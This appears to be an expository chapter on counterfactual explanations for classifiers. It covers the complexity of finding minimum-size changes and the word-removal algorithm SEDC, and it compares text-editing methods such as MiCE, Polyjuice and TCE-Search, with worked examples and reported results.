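Solving this for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the size of a minimum-size change.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size. The class NP contains problems for which a "yes" answer is quick to check given the right evidence. Minimum Change Required is in NP for all the models considered here, because anyone given *y* can count the differences and run the model. A "no" answer has no such shortcut, so a smaller change is enough to refute a claim that a change is minimal, but confirming the claim may be hard. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield one for every problem in NP, but most researchers believe that none exists, a conjecture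 written as P ≠ NP.

The smallest change is easy to find for a perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The algorithm ranks features by how far flipping each one would move the total towards the threshold, then flips the top *k*. If that does not change the class, no other *k* flips can. In the earlier four-word text, this means removing the word with weight 4 and then one of the words with weight 2.

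The smallest change is also easy to find in a decision tree. The algorithm works up from the leaves, computing for each question the fewest answers that must change from that point down to reach the desired class. A leaf with the desired class has a count of 0, and any other leaf has a count of ∞. At each question, the algorithm adds 1 to the count of the branch that the person's answer does not follow, then keeps the smaller of the two branches' counts.

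Suppose a lender's decision tree first splits applicants by whether they have a steady job. Applicants who have one are approved unless they have missed a payment. Applicants without one are approved only if they own a home and have savings. An applicant who owns a home but has no steady job, no savings and a missed payment is refused.

| Question | Applicant's answer | Cost through "no" | Cost through "yes" | Smaller cost |
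|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has savings? | no | 0 + ∞ | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| Owns a home? | yes | 1 + ∞ | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| Has missed a payment? | yes | 1 + 0 | 0 + ∞ | 1 |
| Has a steady job? | no | 0 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 1 |

The last row shows that one change is enough, and following the branches that require the fewest changes shows that this change is to have savings. The algorithm visits each question once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree. Barceló and colleagues prove that it also works for free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. "Free" means that no path tests the same feature twice, which prevents the algorithm from counting one change twice.

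### Why neural networks are harder

For multilayer perceptrons, which are neural networks with at least one hidden layer, Minimum Change Required is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues prove this with a reduction that turns every instance of vertex cover, a problem known to be hard, into an instance of Minimum Change Required. Vertex cover can be pictured as a building whose corridors run between junctions, where a camera at a junction watches every corridor that meets there. The problem is to determine whether *k* cameras can watch every corridor.

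To turn this into a counterfactual problem, give the network one feature per junction, equal to 1 if the junction has a camera and 0 if not. For a corridor between junctions *u* and *v*, a ReLU neuron can compute max(0, 1 − *x*ᵤ − *x*ᵥ), which is 1 if neither end has a camera and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 only if all these neurons output 0, meaning that every corridor is watched. (Barceló and colleagues build their network from neurons that act as logic gates, but the argument is the same.)

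With no cameras, the network outputs 0. Changing at most *k* features can turn the output to 1 if and only if *k* cameras are enough. A fast method for finding the fewest features to change in any neural network would therefore give a fast method for solving vertex cover, and so for every other problem in NP.

An irreducible change can also be much larger than the smallest possible change. Suppose the building has ten corridors, each running from a central junction to a dead end. One camera at the junction can watch them all. Ten cameras, one at each dead end, also work, and removing any one of them leaves a corridor unwatched. A search that only removes unnecessary changes could therefore stop at ten when the minimum is one.

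### Results for other models

A nearest-neighbour model gives an input the majority class among its *k* closest training examples. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, find that the difficulty of computing the closest counterfactual depends on the distance, which they use both to select the neighbours and to measure the change. With numerical features and the Euclidean distance, the computation takes polynomial time for any fixed *k*. The points equally far from two examples form a flat surface, so each class occupies a collection of flat-sided regions. Finding the nearest point in one region is a convex problem, and the algorithm can solve it for every region and keep the closest point.

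Under the Manhattan distance, the surface between two examples bends and the problem is NP-complete, even with a single training example in each class. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose items with enough total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each feature stands for an item, and changing it uses up distance equal to the item's weight and moves the input towards the other class by an amount proportional to the item's value. The Manhattan distance tends to give short explanations, but it can make the closest one harder to find. The problem is also NP-complete for yes-or-no features.

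The survey by Artelt and colleagues collects results of this kind. The table shows its main entries for finding a single smallest change.

| Model | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial time |
| Decision tree or free binary decision diagram | polynomial time |
| Nearest neighbours, numerical features, Euclidean distance, fixed *k* | polynomial time |
| Nearest neighbours, numerical features, Manhattan distance | NP-complete |
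| Nearest neighbours, yes-or-no features | NP-complete |
| ReLU neural network | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of perceptrons | NP-complete |
| Additive trees, including random forests | NP-hard (at least as hard as NP-complete) |

Combining easy models can therefore produce a hard one. The survey also lists monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the output, as solvable in polynomial time. This can be true of irreducible changes, but not of minimum-size ones unless P = NP, because the camera network is monotonic (adding a camera never makes a watched corridor unwatched).

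Requiring the counterfactual to be plausible makes the problem NP-complete even for a perceptron. But this result assumes that plausibility is measured with a neural network, so the difficulty may come from that network rather than from the perceptron.

### Approximately smallest changes

Even finding a change that is guaranteed to be close to the smallest can be hard for ReLU networks. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues showing that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a distance within a factor of roughly ln *n* of the smallest, where *n* is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons, ln *n* is about 6.9.

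Artelt and colleagues prove a more extreme result for the objective of Wachter and colleagues, which adds the squared difference between the model's output and the target to a weighted distance from the original input. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, additive trees and nearest-neighbour models. The theorems assume yes-or-no features, a model that outputs a number instead of a class, and a fixed weight on the distance.

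Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "*x*₁ is false, or *x*₂ is true, or *x*₃ is false". They construct a model that outputs 0 if its input satisfies every condition and at least a huge number *M* otherwise, and they set the target to 0. Any input that fails a condition has a penalty of at least *M*². When some input satisfies every condition, a large enough *M* makes this penalty exceed the best total by more than the guaranteed factor, so the algorithm would have to return a satisfying input and would therefore solve 3-SAT.

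The hard part in this proof is finding any input that hits the target, even a distant one. A valid counterfactual cannot change exponentially more features than the minimum. With 50 yes-or-no features, for example, it changes at most 50 and the minimum is at least one, so the ratio is at most 50. For a classifier, a valid counterfactual is often easy to find, because the training data usually contains examples of the other class.

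### Worst cases and typical cases

If P ≠ NP, an NP-completeness result means that no algorithm is fast for every model of a given kind and every input, but a particular trained model may still be easy to explain. The proofs use models built to encode puzzles, and the number *M* in the 3-SAT proof can be far larger than any weight in an ordinary trained network.

Finding the smallest change is NP-hard for random forests in general, yet MACE found it to within a tiny gap in under two minutes on average. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues likewise report that solvers can explain nearest-neighbour models with hundreds of features and up to about a thousand training examples. In one case, the smallest change that turned a handwritten 4 into a 9 altered 13 of the image's 784 pixels.

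Search times can also differ greatly between inputs to the same model. When Karimi and colleagues minimized the number of changed features for the neural network on the income data, at a gap of 0.001, the search took 4,187 seconds on average, with a spread of ±9,899 seconds. Because times can't be negative, a spread this large means a few searches must have taken far longer than most.

If the minimum is small, testing every smaller change may be enough to confirm it. Suppose a counterfactual changes three of 50 yes-or-no features. There are 50 ways to change one feature and 1,225 ways to change two. If none of these 1,275 changes alters the prediction, three is the minimum. These tests don't require access to the model's internals, but they become impractical as the number of features or changes grows. For the handwritten 4, there are about 10²⁶ ways to choose 12 pixels.

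Artelt and colleagues call for more study of average cases and numerical features, which most of the theory leaves out. They also suggest that users often need only a reasonably good counterfactual, not the best one.

Most methods for neural networks use gradients or evolutionary search and provide no lower bound on the size of the change, so a "minimal" counterfactual is usually just the smallest one the search found.

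Whether the search must be exact depends on the conclusion. If changing only a student's race changes a network's prediction, that is enough to show that the prediction depends on race. The claim that a rejected applicant has no easier route to approval is stronger, because it also covers every change that nobody tried. Ustun and colleagues could make that claim for linear classifiers. For a neural network, it requires an exact search. Without one, the most anyone can tell the applicant is that the search found nothing easier.

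## Explaining a text by the fewest words to remove

A text classifier may use tens of thousands of features, but the search for a smallest change that alters the class is manageable if the only permitted change is to remove words. If the classifier adds up word weights, a simple search finds a smallest set of words to remove whenever removing words can change the class.

This approach is older than the 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), Martens and Provost explained a document's class with a minimal set of words whose removal changes the class. They had released an earlier version, *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, as a working paper in 2011.

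Wachter and colleagues call the 2014 article the machine-learning work closest to their own. They object that its method only removes words, and that its search does not easily extend to continuous variables or to adding words. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who include Provost, reply that it was a mistake to see the framework as specific to documents. Their own version can handle numbers by replacing them with fixed values, but it does not search for the smallest sufficient change in each number.

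### The definition

Suppose a classifier *C* puts a document *D* in class *c*. Let *D* \ *E* be the document that remains after removing every occurrence of the words in a set *E*. Martens and Provost count *E* as an explanation if it meets three conditions:

1. Every word in *E* occurs in *D*.
2. *C*(*D* \ *E*) ≠ *c*, so removing the whole set changes the class.
3. *C*(*D* \ *E*′) = *c* for every proper subset *E*′ of *E*, so removing only part of the set does not.

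The third condition makes the set of removed words irreducible. Martens and Provost call such a set "minimal" and call a set with the fewest possible words "minimum-sized".

The size of an explanation is the number of distinct words in it. If "casino" occurs ten times in a message, removing it counts as one change, although the edit distance is 10.

### Why removal suits text

Tabular datasets usually have few features. Martens and Provost report a median of 18.5 for a popular collection of benchmarks. A document classifier typically has a feature for every word in its vocabulary, but most of these are zero for any given document. A page with 100 distinct words therefore has 100 candidates for removal, however large the vocabulary is. The candidates are also readable words, so a short list of them may need no further interpretation.

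Removing a word also avoids having to choose how much to change a feature's value. Tf-idf, a common way to represent a word, multiplies the number of times it occurs in the document by log(*n*/*n*ⱼ), where *n* is the number of documents and *n*ⱼ is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs three times in a document, and appears in 100 of 10,000 documents, has a value of 3 × log 100, or about 13.8. Removing the word always makes its value zero. In a table, by contrast, setting someone's income to zero describes a person who earns nothing, rather than removing information about income.

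Martens and Provost were also mainly interested in explaining why a classifier takes a document out of its default class. In their example, a company keeps advertisements off web pages with adult content. The classifier puts a page in the default class, "non-adult", unless it finds evidence of such content. Explaining why it flagged a page therefore means finding the words whose removal would return the page to the default class.

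### Why not test every set of words?

Testing every word, then every pair, and so on would always find a minimum-size change, but most documents have too many sets of words to test. A 500-word document has 255,244,687,600 sets of 5 words, which would take about eight years to check at a thousand tests per second.

*Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) tested this method on a model that predicts people's gender from the films they have watched. Films play the same role as words in a document. For someone who had watched 34 films, the smallest explanation contained six, and finding it took 117 minutes. For someone with 151 films, the program ran out of memory after the fourth round, which involved more than 20 million sets of films.

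### The SEDC algorithm

Martens and Provost's alternative is SEDC, short for Search for Explanations for Document Classification. It requires a classifier that returns a score as well as a class, and it works as follows:

1. Remove each word by itself and compute the new score. If the class changes, record the word as an explanation. Otherwise, keep it as a partial set.
2. Choose the partial set whose removal moves the score furthest towards a change of class. Form every set that adds one more word to it.
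3. Discard any new set that contains a known explanation, because it would include unnecessary words.
4. Score the remaining new sets. Record those that change the class, keep the others as partial sets, and return to step 2.

The published version stops after 30 rounds. It keeps all the partial sets, so it can go back to an earlier one if expanding the current set stops making progress.

In the four-word text from the opening section, word *a* has weight 4 and words *b*, *c* and *d* each have weight 2. The classifier labels the text positive if the weights total at least 5.

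| Round | Set expanded | Sets tested and totals left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | {*a*}: 6; {*b*}, {*c*}, {*d*}: 8 each | no explanation |
| 1 | {*a*} | {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*}, {*a*, *d*}: 4 each | three explanations |
| 2 | {*b*} | {*b*, *c*}, {*b*, *d*}: 6 each | no explanation |
| 3 | {*b*, *c*} | {*b*, *c*, *d*}: 4 | a fourth explanation |

In round 2, SEDC discards {*a*, *b*} because it is already an explanation, and in round 3 it discards {*a*, *b*, *c*} because it contains one. SEDC finds all four irreducible changes in ten tests, starting with the three of minimum size.

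### Why the first explanation is the smallest for a linear model

In a linear model, each word contributes a fixed amount to the score, equal to its weight times its value in the document. Removing the word lowers the score by that amount, regardless of which other words are missing. SEDC therefore removes words in descending order of contribution, like the perceptron algorithm in the previous section. No other set of the same size can lower the score by more, so the first explanation it finds has the minimum size.

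Martens and Provost prove this for features that record a word's presence, its frequency or its tf-idf value. It also holds if the model converts its score into a probability, since a higher score still gives a higher probability. The guarantee does not extend to a system that chooses among several classes by combining linear models, because removing a word can then affect more than one score.

The search is also fast. To find an explanation of *s* words in a document with *m* distinct words, SEDC needs at most about *s* × *m* tests, regardless of vocabulary size. Finding 15 words in a page with 200 distinct words therefore takes at most about 3,000 tests.

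### Where the search fails

The proof breaks down if the effect of removing one word depends on which others are present. The "or" system that Fernández-Loría and colleagues use against importance scores is a small example. Its score is

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the system returns a yes if the score is at least 1. If the features are three words in a text, the full text scores 22. Removing A₃ leaves 2, whereas removing either of the others leaves 11, so SEDC begins with A₃. Removing A₁ or A₂ as well leaves 1, which is still a yes. The first set to change the decision therefore contains all three words, although removing A₁ and A₂ would have been enough.

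Martens and Provost propose an extra step that checks whether part of an explanation is enough on its own. Here it would drop A₃ and leave the right answer. They report that they never needed this step in their experiments.

Trimming does not help if the smaller explanation uses different words. Suppose a spam filter gives a message one point each for "free", "offer" and "prize", and five points if it contains "casino", "poker" or both. It blocks messages with six points or more. A message with all five words scores 8. Removing only "casino" or only "poker" leaves the score at 8, because the other word still earns the five points. SEDC therefore removes "free", "offer" and "prize", which lowers the score to 5 and unblocks the message. All three removals are necessary, so there is nothing to trim, but removing just "casino" and "poker" would also have unblocked the message, with a score of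 3.

To look for such cases, Martens and Provost tried replacing two words in an explanation with one new word, three with two, and so on, for up to 5,000 combinations. This shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, by one word each, and took up to two hours per explanation. Small substitutions therefore rarely improved SEDC's results, but such a limited search cannot show that they were of minimum size. Unless P = NP, the hardness results for neural networks rule out a fast method that can always determine whether an explanation is of minimum size.

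Another problem is that SEDC has no basis for choosing which word to expand when no single removal affects the score, so it may use up its rounds on poor choices. Ramon and colleagues encountered this when they compared SEDC with LIME-C, which ranks features by LIME's importance weights and removes them in that order until the class changes. They used 13 datasets and allowed up to 30 features in an explanation. For non-linear models, SEDC explained 88.5% of decisions on average and LIME-C explained 91.8%.

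The difference came from behavioural data, such as Facebook likes, where SEDC explained 70% of the non-linear model's decisions and LIME-C explained 93%. On the three text datasets, both methods explained nearly every decision, with a median explanation length of one or two words. For the linear model on newsgroup posts, explanations found by removing words at random had a median length of 11 words, compared with two for SEDC.

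### The web-page study

Martens and Provost tested SEDC on 25,706 web pages from a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable sites. People had labelled half of the pages as adult content. The vocabulary had 73,730 words. They trained a linear and a non-linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier. These correctly classified 96.2% and 93.3% of the pages kept out of training. The table shows the results with explanations limited to 30 words.

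| Model | Pages explained | Average size of smallest explanation | Average time to first explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 84% | 15.1 words | 3 seconds |
| Non-linear | 82% | 11.1 words | 169 seconds |

The non-linear model took longer mainly because each evaluation of the model was slower, not because the search had to go back more often.

Martens and Provost call these explanations concise because they use a tiny fraction of the vocabulary. Comparing them with the number of words on the page is a stricter test. One explanation had 4 of a page's 89 distinct words, but another had 35 of 180. The averages also leave out pages that had no explanation within 30 words. Some of those pages contained so much evidence of adult content that removing 30 words could not change their classification.

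Explanations can be much shorter on other material. In a second study, Martens and Provost trained classifiers to recognize seven broad topics, using about 20,000 posts from 20 internet newsgroups. The smallest explanations, which were limited to ten words, averaged between 1.8 and 3.3 words, depending on the topic and the model. In one case, the word "atheist" alone explained why a classifier had put a post about organ donation in the atheism category.

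For the linear model, SEDC also found many alternative explanations for the web pages, with an average of 12 of the smallest size per page. One page's explanation was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult", and replacing "enter" with "erotica" gave another of the same size. Many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. The model had apparently learned to recognize these pages, which would explain why "welcome" and "enter" counted as evidence.

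A general list of the model's highest-weighted words would have been a poor substitute. The explanations for 100 pages used 810 different words, some of them Spanish. The list would have needed more than 2,000 words to explain even half of the pages.

### What the explanations revealed about labels

The explanations were especially useful for pages that the linear model classified as adult but people had labelled as non-adult. SEDC explained 90% of these apparent errors, with an average of 9.2 words. It explained 76% of the pages on which the model and the label agreed, with an average of 15.3 words, so the apparent errors tended to be based on less evidence.

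In some cases, the label seemed to be wrong. The explanation with 35 words included "porn", "nudity", "hardcore" and "explicit", and Martens and Provost concluded that the page probably did contain adult content. The labels came from several sources, including paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so errors were likely.

Other explanations pointed to mistakes by the model. For one page, removing "searches" and "airline" was enough to change the class. For another, the explanation included "investments", "index" and "fund", which have no obvious connection with adult content. Martens and Provost looked for the most similar page and found one in the adult class that shared 44 of its 57 distinct words. It seemed to be a list of links on many subjects. Its label might have been wrong, or the adult content might have been in images that the classifier could not use. The developers could not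 tell which from the explanation alone, but it gave them a specific page to check.

### The limits of removing words

Removal works less well for explaining why a classifier did not put a text in a class, because the text must already contain some evidence for that class. Martens and Provost could explain all 46 adult pages that the linear model had missed, because each contained such evidence but other words outweighed it. For example, removing "watch" and "bikini" from one page was enough for the model to classify it as adult. When a page has no such evidence, Martens and Provost note that the explanation is often just that it lacked all of the countless word combinations that would have led the model to flag it. They leave this question aside as a different problem.

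Allowing only removals also excludes some of the simplest changes to a text. Inserting "not" into "the film was dull" reverses its meaning with one word, while removing "dull" leaves "the film was", which expresses no opinion. Methods that insert and replace words can add the "not".

Removing words can leave fragments that cause problems for some classifiers. The classifiers in the web-page study ignored word order, so broken grammar did not affect their output. A model that uses word order may have been trained on no complete review resembling "the film was", and its output may depend on how it handles unfamiliar text.

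Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how unreliable models can be on such fragments. They kept removing the least important word from an input as long as the prediction stayed the same. In one test, a model read a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla and answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When they reduced the question to the single word "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across the dataset, the shortened questions averaged 2.3 words. When people tried to answer shortened questions from the same passages, their scores fell from 81 to 32 out of 100.

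These experiments show that a model's output on a fragment can be a poor guide to how it uses the same words in a full sentence. Because they looked for predictions that stayed the same, they do not measure how often removing words changes the class merely because the remaining text is strange. Training also affects how a model responds to fragments. When Feng and colleagues trained the question-answering model further to be uncertain about fragments, the average shortened question grew to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on complete questions.

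## Rewriting a text with small, fluent edits

Replacing words avoids the fragments that removal leaves behind. An editor is a system that rewrites a text to change a classifier's output, for example by turning "the film was dull" into "the film was gripping". A 20-word sentence has only 20 single words to remove, but with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 600,000 ways to replace one word and about 170 billion ways to replace two. Most of the results are nonsense, so editors get natural replacements from a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text which words are likely in a given context.

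### Size, fluency and flip rate

An edit should be small, read naturally and change the classifier's output. Researchers measure its size with edit distance or an alternative. They also score the text's fluency, or how natural it is, and report the flip rate, which is the share of inputs for which a method produces a valid counterfactual.

Smaller edits are often less fluent or less likely to change the class. In the review "A dreadful film. I hated every minute.", replacing "hated" with "loved" may change the class, but the review then contradicts itself. Replacing "dreadful" as well fixes this and makes a change of class more likely, but it doubles the edit distance. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar conflict in methods that first choose which words to replace and then fill the gaps. Replacing too many words takes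 the text further from the original, and replacing too few may leave the class unchanged.

People can write good edits, but slowly. The survey cites a 2019 estimate that each one takes four to five minutes and costs about $0.80 to write and check. The gradient search that Wachter and colleagues used for tables is also hard to apply directly to text, because it relies on small adjustments, such as raising an income by one pound, and there is no equally small step from "dull" towards "gripping".

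### How MiCE trains its editor

Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE), a method by Ross and colleagues, is often a baseline for later editing methods. It edits a text towards a chosen class, because the right edit depends on which class is chosen. Ross and colleagues give the example "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", to which the answer is a drawer. Deleting "not" changes the answer to a bed, and replacing "clean" with "dirty" changes it to a laundry hamper. In their experiments, the target is the class to which the classifier gives the second-highest probability.

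The editor is a version of T5, a language model that had already learned to fill gaps in text. Ross and colleagues train it further on the classifier's own training texts:

1. For each token (a word or part of a word), they compute how strongly a slight change to its numerical representation would affect the classifier's score for the text's class. This is the token's gradient.
2. They hide the tokens with the largest gradients, choosing a share between 20% and 55% at random, and put a single gap in place of each run of hidden tokens.
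3. They write the class in front of the text and train the editor to restore what they hid.

For example, the editor might receive the label "negative" and the text "The film was ___ and I left ___", and learn to supply "dull" and "early". Since the gaps replace words the classifier relies on, the editor learns which words tend to go with each label. If it later receives the same gaps with the label "positive", it will tend to fill them with favourable words.

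The label can be the true class or the classifier's prediction, so someone without labelled data can train an editor. But the method works only for classifiers with gradients, such as neural networks.

### How MiCE searches for an edit

To explain a prediction, MiCE masks the tokens with the largest gradients, puts the target class in front of the text, and has the editor fill in the gaps. It then runs the classifier on the edited texts.

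A binary search determines how much of the text to hide, within a range from 0 to 55%. It starts at 27.5%, which is about 63 tokens in a review of 230, and the editor writes 15 versions. If the classifier assigns any version to the target class, the search tries a smaller share, 13.75%; otherwise it tries 41.25%. Four such steps narrow the range to about 3.4 percentage points, or 8 tokens.

If no version has reached the target class, MiCE keeps the three with the highest probability of that class and edits them again, for up to three rounds in all. Keeping a few of the best candidates at each stage is called beam search. MiCE stops as soon as it has a valid edit and does not use the remaining rounds to look for a smaller one.

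The first round can produce 4 × 15 = 60 versions, and each later round can produce 3 × 4 × 15 = 180, so a full search can produce 420. Ross and colleagues report that the search takes about 15 seconds per film review on average.

The binary search is a shortcut, and it assumes that if hiding some share of the text is enough, hiding more is also enough. This can fail because the editor samples its words at random, so it may succeed with a small share after failing with a larger one. The share hidden can also differ from the edit distance, because the editor can put an original word back or write several words in one gap.

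### Flip rates and edit sizes

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on three tasks: classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, sorting newsgroup posts into six topics, and answering multiple-choice questions about passages from the RACE dataset. For RACE, MiCE edits the passage but not the question or the answers. The table shows the results for editors trained on the classifier's predictions.

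| Dataset | Flip rate | Edit distance as a share of words | Fluency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 100% | 17.3% | 0.981 |
| Newsgroups | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.968 |
| RACE | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.981 |

An edit distance of 17.3% is a small part of a 230-word review, but a reader still has to work through about 40 word changes. Training on true labels raised the flip rate on RACE to 94.5%, but made the edits slightly larger on all three datasets.

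To measure fluency, Ross and colleagues hide each token in turn and record how poorly a language model predicts it. They then divide the average for the edited text by the average for the original, so a ratio below 1 means that the edited text is more predictable. The ratios are close to 1, but they come from the same pretrained version of T5 that the editor was built on, so they may be biased towards the editor's choice of words.

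One question from RACE asks how Ann and her children will travel to Linda's home. In the passage, Linda promises to meet them at the train station, and the model answers "by train". MiCE changes the answer to "on foot" by editing the passage so that Linda promises to meet them at "your home on foot", and replacing "town" with "house" in the next sentence.

Edits can also help a developer find out why a model made a mistake. In another passage, George takes Mark up in his small plane once. Afterwards, Mark thanks him for "those two trips", joking that they were his first and his last. The model answered that Mark had gone up twice. MiCE changed only the last few sentences, so that Mark no longer mentions two trips, and the model then answered correctly. Ross and colleagues suggest that a developer might then check whether the model has trouble with non-literal language.

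### Why the training matters

Ross and colleagues also ran versions of MiCE with parts of the method removed. The table shows edit distances as a share of words.

| Version | IMDB | Newsgroups | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 17.3% | 26.1% | 33.1% |
| Trained on randomly chosen gaps | 25.7% | 37.8% | 44.0% |
| No further training of T5 | 36.0% | 41.8% | not tested |

On IMDB, the flip rate hardly changed. Even the untrained editor flipped 99.5% of reviews, but its edits were twice as large. The search makes so many attempts that it nearly always finds a version that changes the class, so a high flip rate on IMDB is weak evidence of a good editor. On RACE, the harder task, training on random gaps also reduced the flip rate, from 91.5% to 79.9%.

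The labels account for most of the benefit of training. On IMDB, edits changed an average of 17.3% of words when the editor received labels in both training and the search, 32.7% when it received them only in training, 36.2% when it received them only during the search, and 36.9% when it never received them. The untrained editor averaged 36.0%, so training without labels did not make edits smaller.

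### Comparison with human edits

Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human edits to judge whether they were small by human standards. They used film reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the sentiment, and selected the 76 for which the human edit also changed the classifier's prediction. MiCE changed the prediction for all 76. Its edits had an average distance of 0.179 and a fluency ratio of 0.949, compared with 0.149 and 1.01 for the human edits.

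Ross and colleagues describe the human and MiCE edits as comparable. However, because the human edits were valid and smaller on average, MiCE must have missed a smaller valid edit for at least some of these reviews. The human editors were trying to change the review's meaning, not this classifier's output.

MiCE and people also tended to change different words. On average, MiCE changed only 29.8% of the original tokens that people changed. Ross and colleagues conclude that one text may have several informative edits.

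### Minimal in what sense?

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are not minimal "in a precise sense". They would like the edits to be irreducible, but they say the search takes too much computation for MiCE to guarantee this. In the example about Ann's journey, replacing "town" with "house" may have been unnecessary. Restoring "town" and rerunning the classifier would show whether the replacement was needed, but MiCE has no such step.

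*Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems* (Benoit Cea, 2026) presents MMiCE, a reworking of MiCE that runs all its search rounds even after finding a valid edit. It then returns the smallest valid edit among the candidates it has kept. The user can measure size by edit distance, similarity of meaning, or MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. MMiCE handles English film reviews, Chilean tweets that may contain hate speech, and Spanish radiology reports.

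MMiCE can discard the smallest edit it finds. It ranks candidates by their probability of the target class and uses size only to break ties. It can therefore choose a larger edit that crosses the decision boundary by a wide margin over a smaller one that barely crosses it.

A radiology report can mention several findings, so these reports required a different kind of target. Benoit Cea has MMiCE change one finding at a time, for example from "nodules" to "no nodules". On IMDB, the thesis reports much smaller edits than MiCE's. But it takes MiCE's figures from the original paper, which explained a different classifier, and this may account for part of the difference.

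### Editing without the classifier

Polyjuice, which Tongshuang Wu and colleagues released in 2021, rewrites sentences without consulting a classifier. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods, Wu's team trained the language model GPT-2 on existing pairs of original and counterfactual sentences. A user can ask for a particular type of edit. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) uses eight types, including adding a negation, changing a quantity, inserting or deleting words, and shuffling phrases.

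To explain a classifier with Polyjuice, a user generates several rewrites, runs the classifier on each, and keeps those that change its output the most. This selection does not favour small edits, because a rewrite that replaces the whole sentence may change the output more than one that adds "not".

The survey questions whether such examples reflect the classifier well, since the classifier only filters them. Yet any rewrite that changes the class is a true counterfactual, however it was produced. The practical drawback is that many rewrites will fail, and nothing steers the successful ones towards the decision boundary.

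Polyjuice also needs suitable examples to learn from. *TIGTEC* (2023), which describes another editor, notes that many classification tasks have no collection of counterfactuals to train on. *AutoCAD* (2022) adds that because Polyjuice does not aim at a particular class, people still have to label its output before using it as training data. But Polyjuice needs only one run of the language model for each rewrite, and the same editor can serve many classifiers.

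### Searching under a chosen distance

In MiCE and Polyjuice, training determines what counts as a good edit. *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2024) lets the user choose the distance measure, then searches for a valid text that minimizes it. Changing the measure requires no retraining, and the method does not need the classifier's gradients.

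The TCE-Search method changes one word at a time. It can delete a word, or use a language model trained on texts from the target class to replace or insert one. It can also replace a word with one of the same part of speech from a list of words unusually common in the target class. For sentiment, it also tries antonyms. It discards any text that is much less predictable than the original, as measured by a language model.

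The search gives each candidate text *t* a score and expands the one with the lowest:

*f*(*t*) = (1 − *w*) *g*(*t*) + *w* *h*(*t*)

Here *g* is the distance from the original text, and *h* measures how far the candidate is from being valid. If the target class needs a probability of τ and currently has *p*, then *h* = (τ − *p*)/τ, or 0 if *p* is at least τ. The weight *w* starts at 1, so the search at first ignores distance and looks for any valid text. It then repeatedly halves *w* and searches again until it runs out of time.

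Suppose τ is 0.5. One candidate changes 10% of the words and gives the target class a probability of 0.2, so *g* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.6. Another changes 30% and reaches 0.4, so *g* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.2.

| Weight *w* | Score of the smaller change | Score of the larger change | Expanded first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | larger |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | larger |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.275 | smaller |

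TCE-Search always returns a valid counterfactual, because it starts with the nearest training text that already belongs to the target class and replaces it only when it finds a closer valid one. The final answer is not guaranteed to be the closest, because *h* is only a rough guide and the search may reach a larger valid edit before a smaller one.

Gilo and Markovitch compared their method, TCE-Search, with MiCE on texts of up to 256 words, using the same IMDB classifier as Ross and colleagues. The table shows the average edit distance per word of the original text and the average cosine distance. For the cosine distance, a language model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the distance depends on the angle between the two vectors. They ran TCE-Search separately for each distance.

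| Dataset | Edit distance, TCE-Search | Edit distance, MiCE | Cosine distance, TCE-Search | Cosine distance, MiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.560 | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.084 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.448 | 0.320 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| Tweets about airlines | 0.257 | 0.269 | 0.047 | 0.100 |
| SST film reviews | 0.207 | 0.256 | 0.043 | 0.110 |

Gilo and Markovitch conclude that TCE-Search's counterfactuals are generally closer to the original. They were closer by cosine distance on all four datasets. By edit distance, however, MiCE's edits were clearly smaller on the Yelp and Amazon reviews, and the difference on the airline tweets was not statistically significant. MiCE can replace many words at once, which may help with longer reviews. TCE-Search builds a large edit word by word, and a limit of 2,000 calls to its language models may have stopped it early.

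On single sentences, TCE-Search had a much lower average edit distance than Polyjuice, at 0.14 compared with 0.799 for news items and 0.085 compared with 0.562 for film reviews. Polyjuice's averages include its failures. When it didn't produce a valid edit in ten attempts, Gilo and Markovitch substituted the nearest training text of the target class, which would usually be a completely different sentence. TCE-Search also used far more computation.

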